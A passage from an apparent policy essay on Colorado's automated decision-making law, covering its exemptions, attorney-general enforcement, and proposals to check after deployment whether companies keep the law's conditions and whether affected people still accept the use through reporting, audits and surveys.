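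Many uses are exempt from these duties, including most decisions by healthcare providers covered by federal privacy law and medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees. Software that reads hospital scans would probably be exempt on both grounds, but hospitals must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies.

Enforcement is also limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the law's requirements, usually after giving a company 60 days to fix the problem, and people can't sue under the act itself. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first budget year and assumed the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, or about two days a week. The attorney general's office has said it will at first focus on "egregious and intentional violations", according to a US Chamber of Commerce submission, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing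 the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The Chamber complained that this promise doesn't bind the office and asked for at least twelve months to comply. Businesses therefore doubt that a non-binding assurance will last, much like poll respondents who answer "no" because they expect a safeguard to be dropped.

### Asking again after deployment

When people accept a use of AI in advance, they are predicting how they will feel about terms that nobody has yet experienced. Regulators can test that prediction later by checking whether companies kept the conditions and whether people still accept the use on the terms they actually got.

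Colorado law requires a small part of the first check. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many enforcement actions the office has brought and how many companies got time to fix a violation. But this requirement expires on January 1, 2030, so the law guarantees only two reports. The reports also won't show how many companies comply, because a low number of cases could mean either that companies are obeying the law or that nobody is looking for violations.

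More useful figures would be how many people asked for a human review, how many companies refused because they considered it commercially unreasonable, and how many reviews changed the result. The law requires companies to keep for three years any records "reasonably necessary" to demonstrate compliance, so the attorney general could try to require these figures through the rules the office is writing. If reviewers almost never change a decision, the system may be very accurate, or the reviewers may be approving whatever it produces. An auditor could tell the difference by adding cases with known errors without telling the reviewers.

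To find out whether people still accept the terms, a pollster should survey a random sample of everyone a system has made a decision about, including those who received favourable decisions. An open complaints page would attract mainly people who received unfavourable ones. The survey would describe the review as companies actually provide it, including its delays and refusals, and ask whether the use is acceptable on those terms.

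Interviewing the same people before and after the law takes effect would make changes in their answers easier to detect. Annenberg's margin of error for the rise in opposition to data centers was 4.9 points when it compared the two full samples, but 3.6 when it measured changes in each person's answer. Legislators could also decide in advance what would happen after a bad result. Permission to use AI in hiring might, for instance, expire after three years unless records showed that applicants who asked for a human review had received one.
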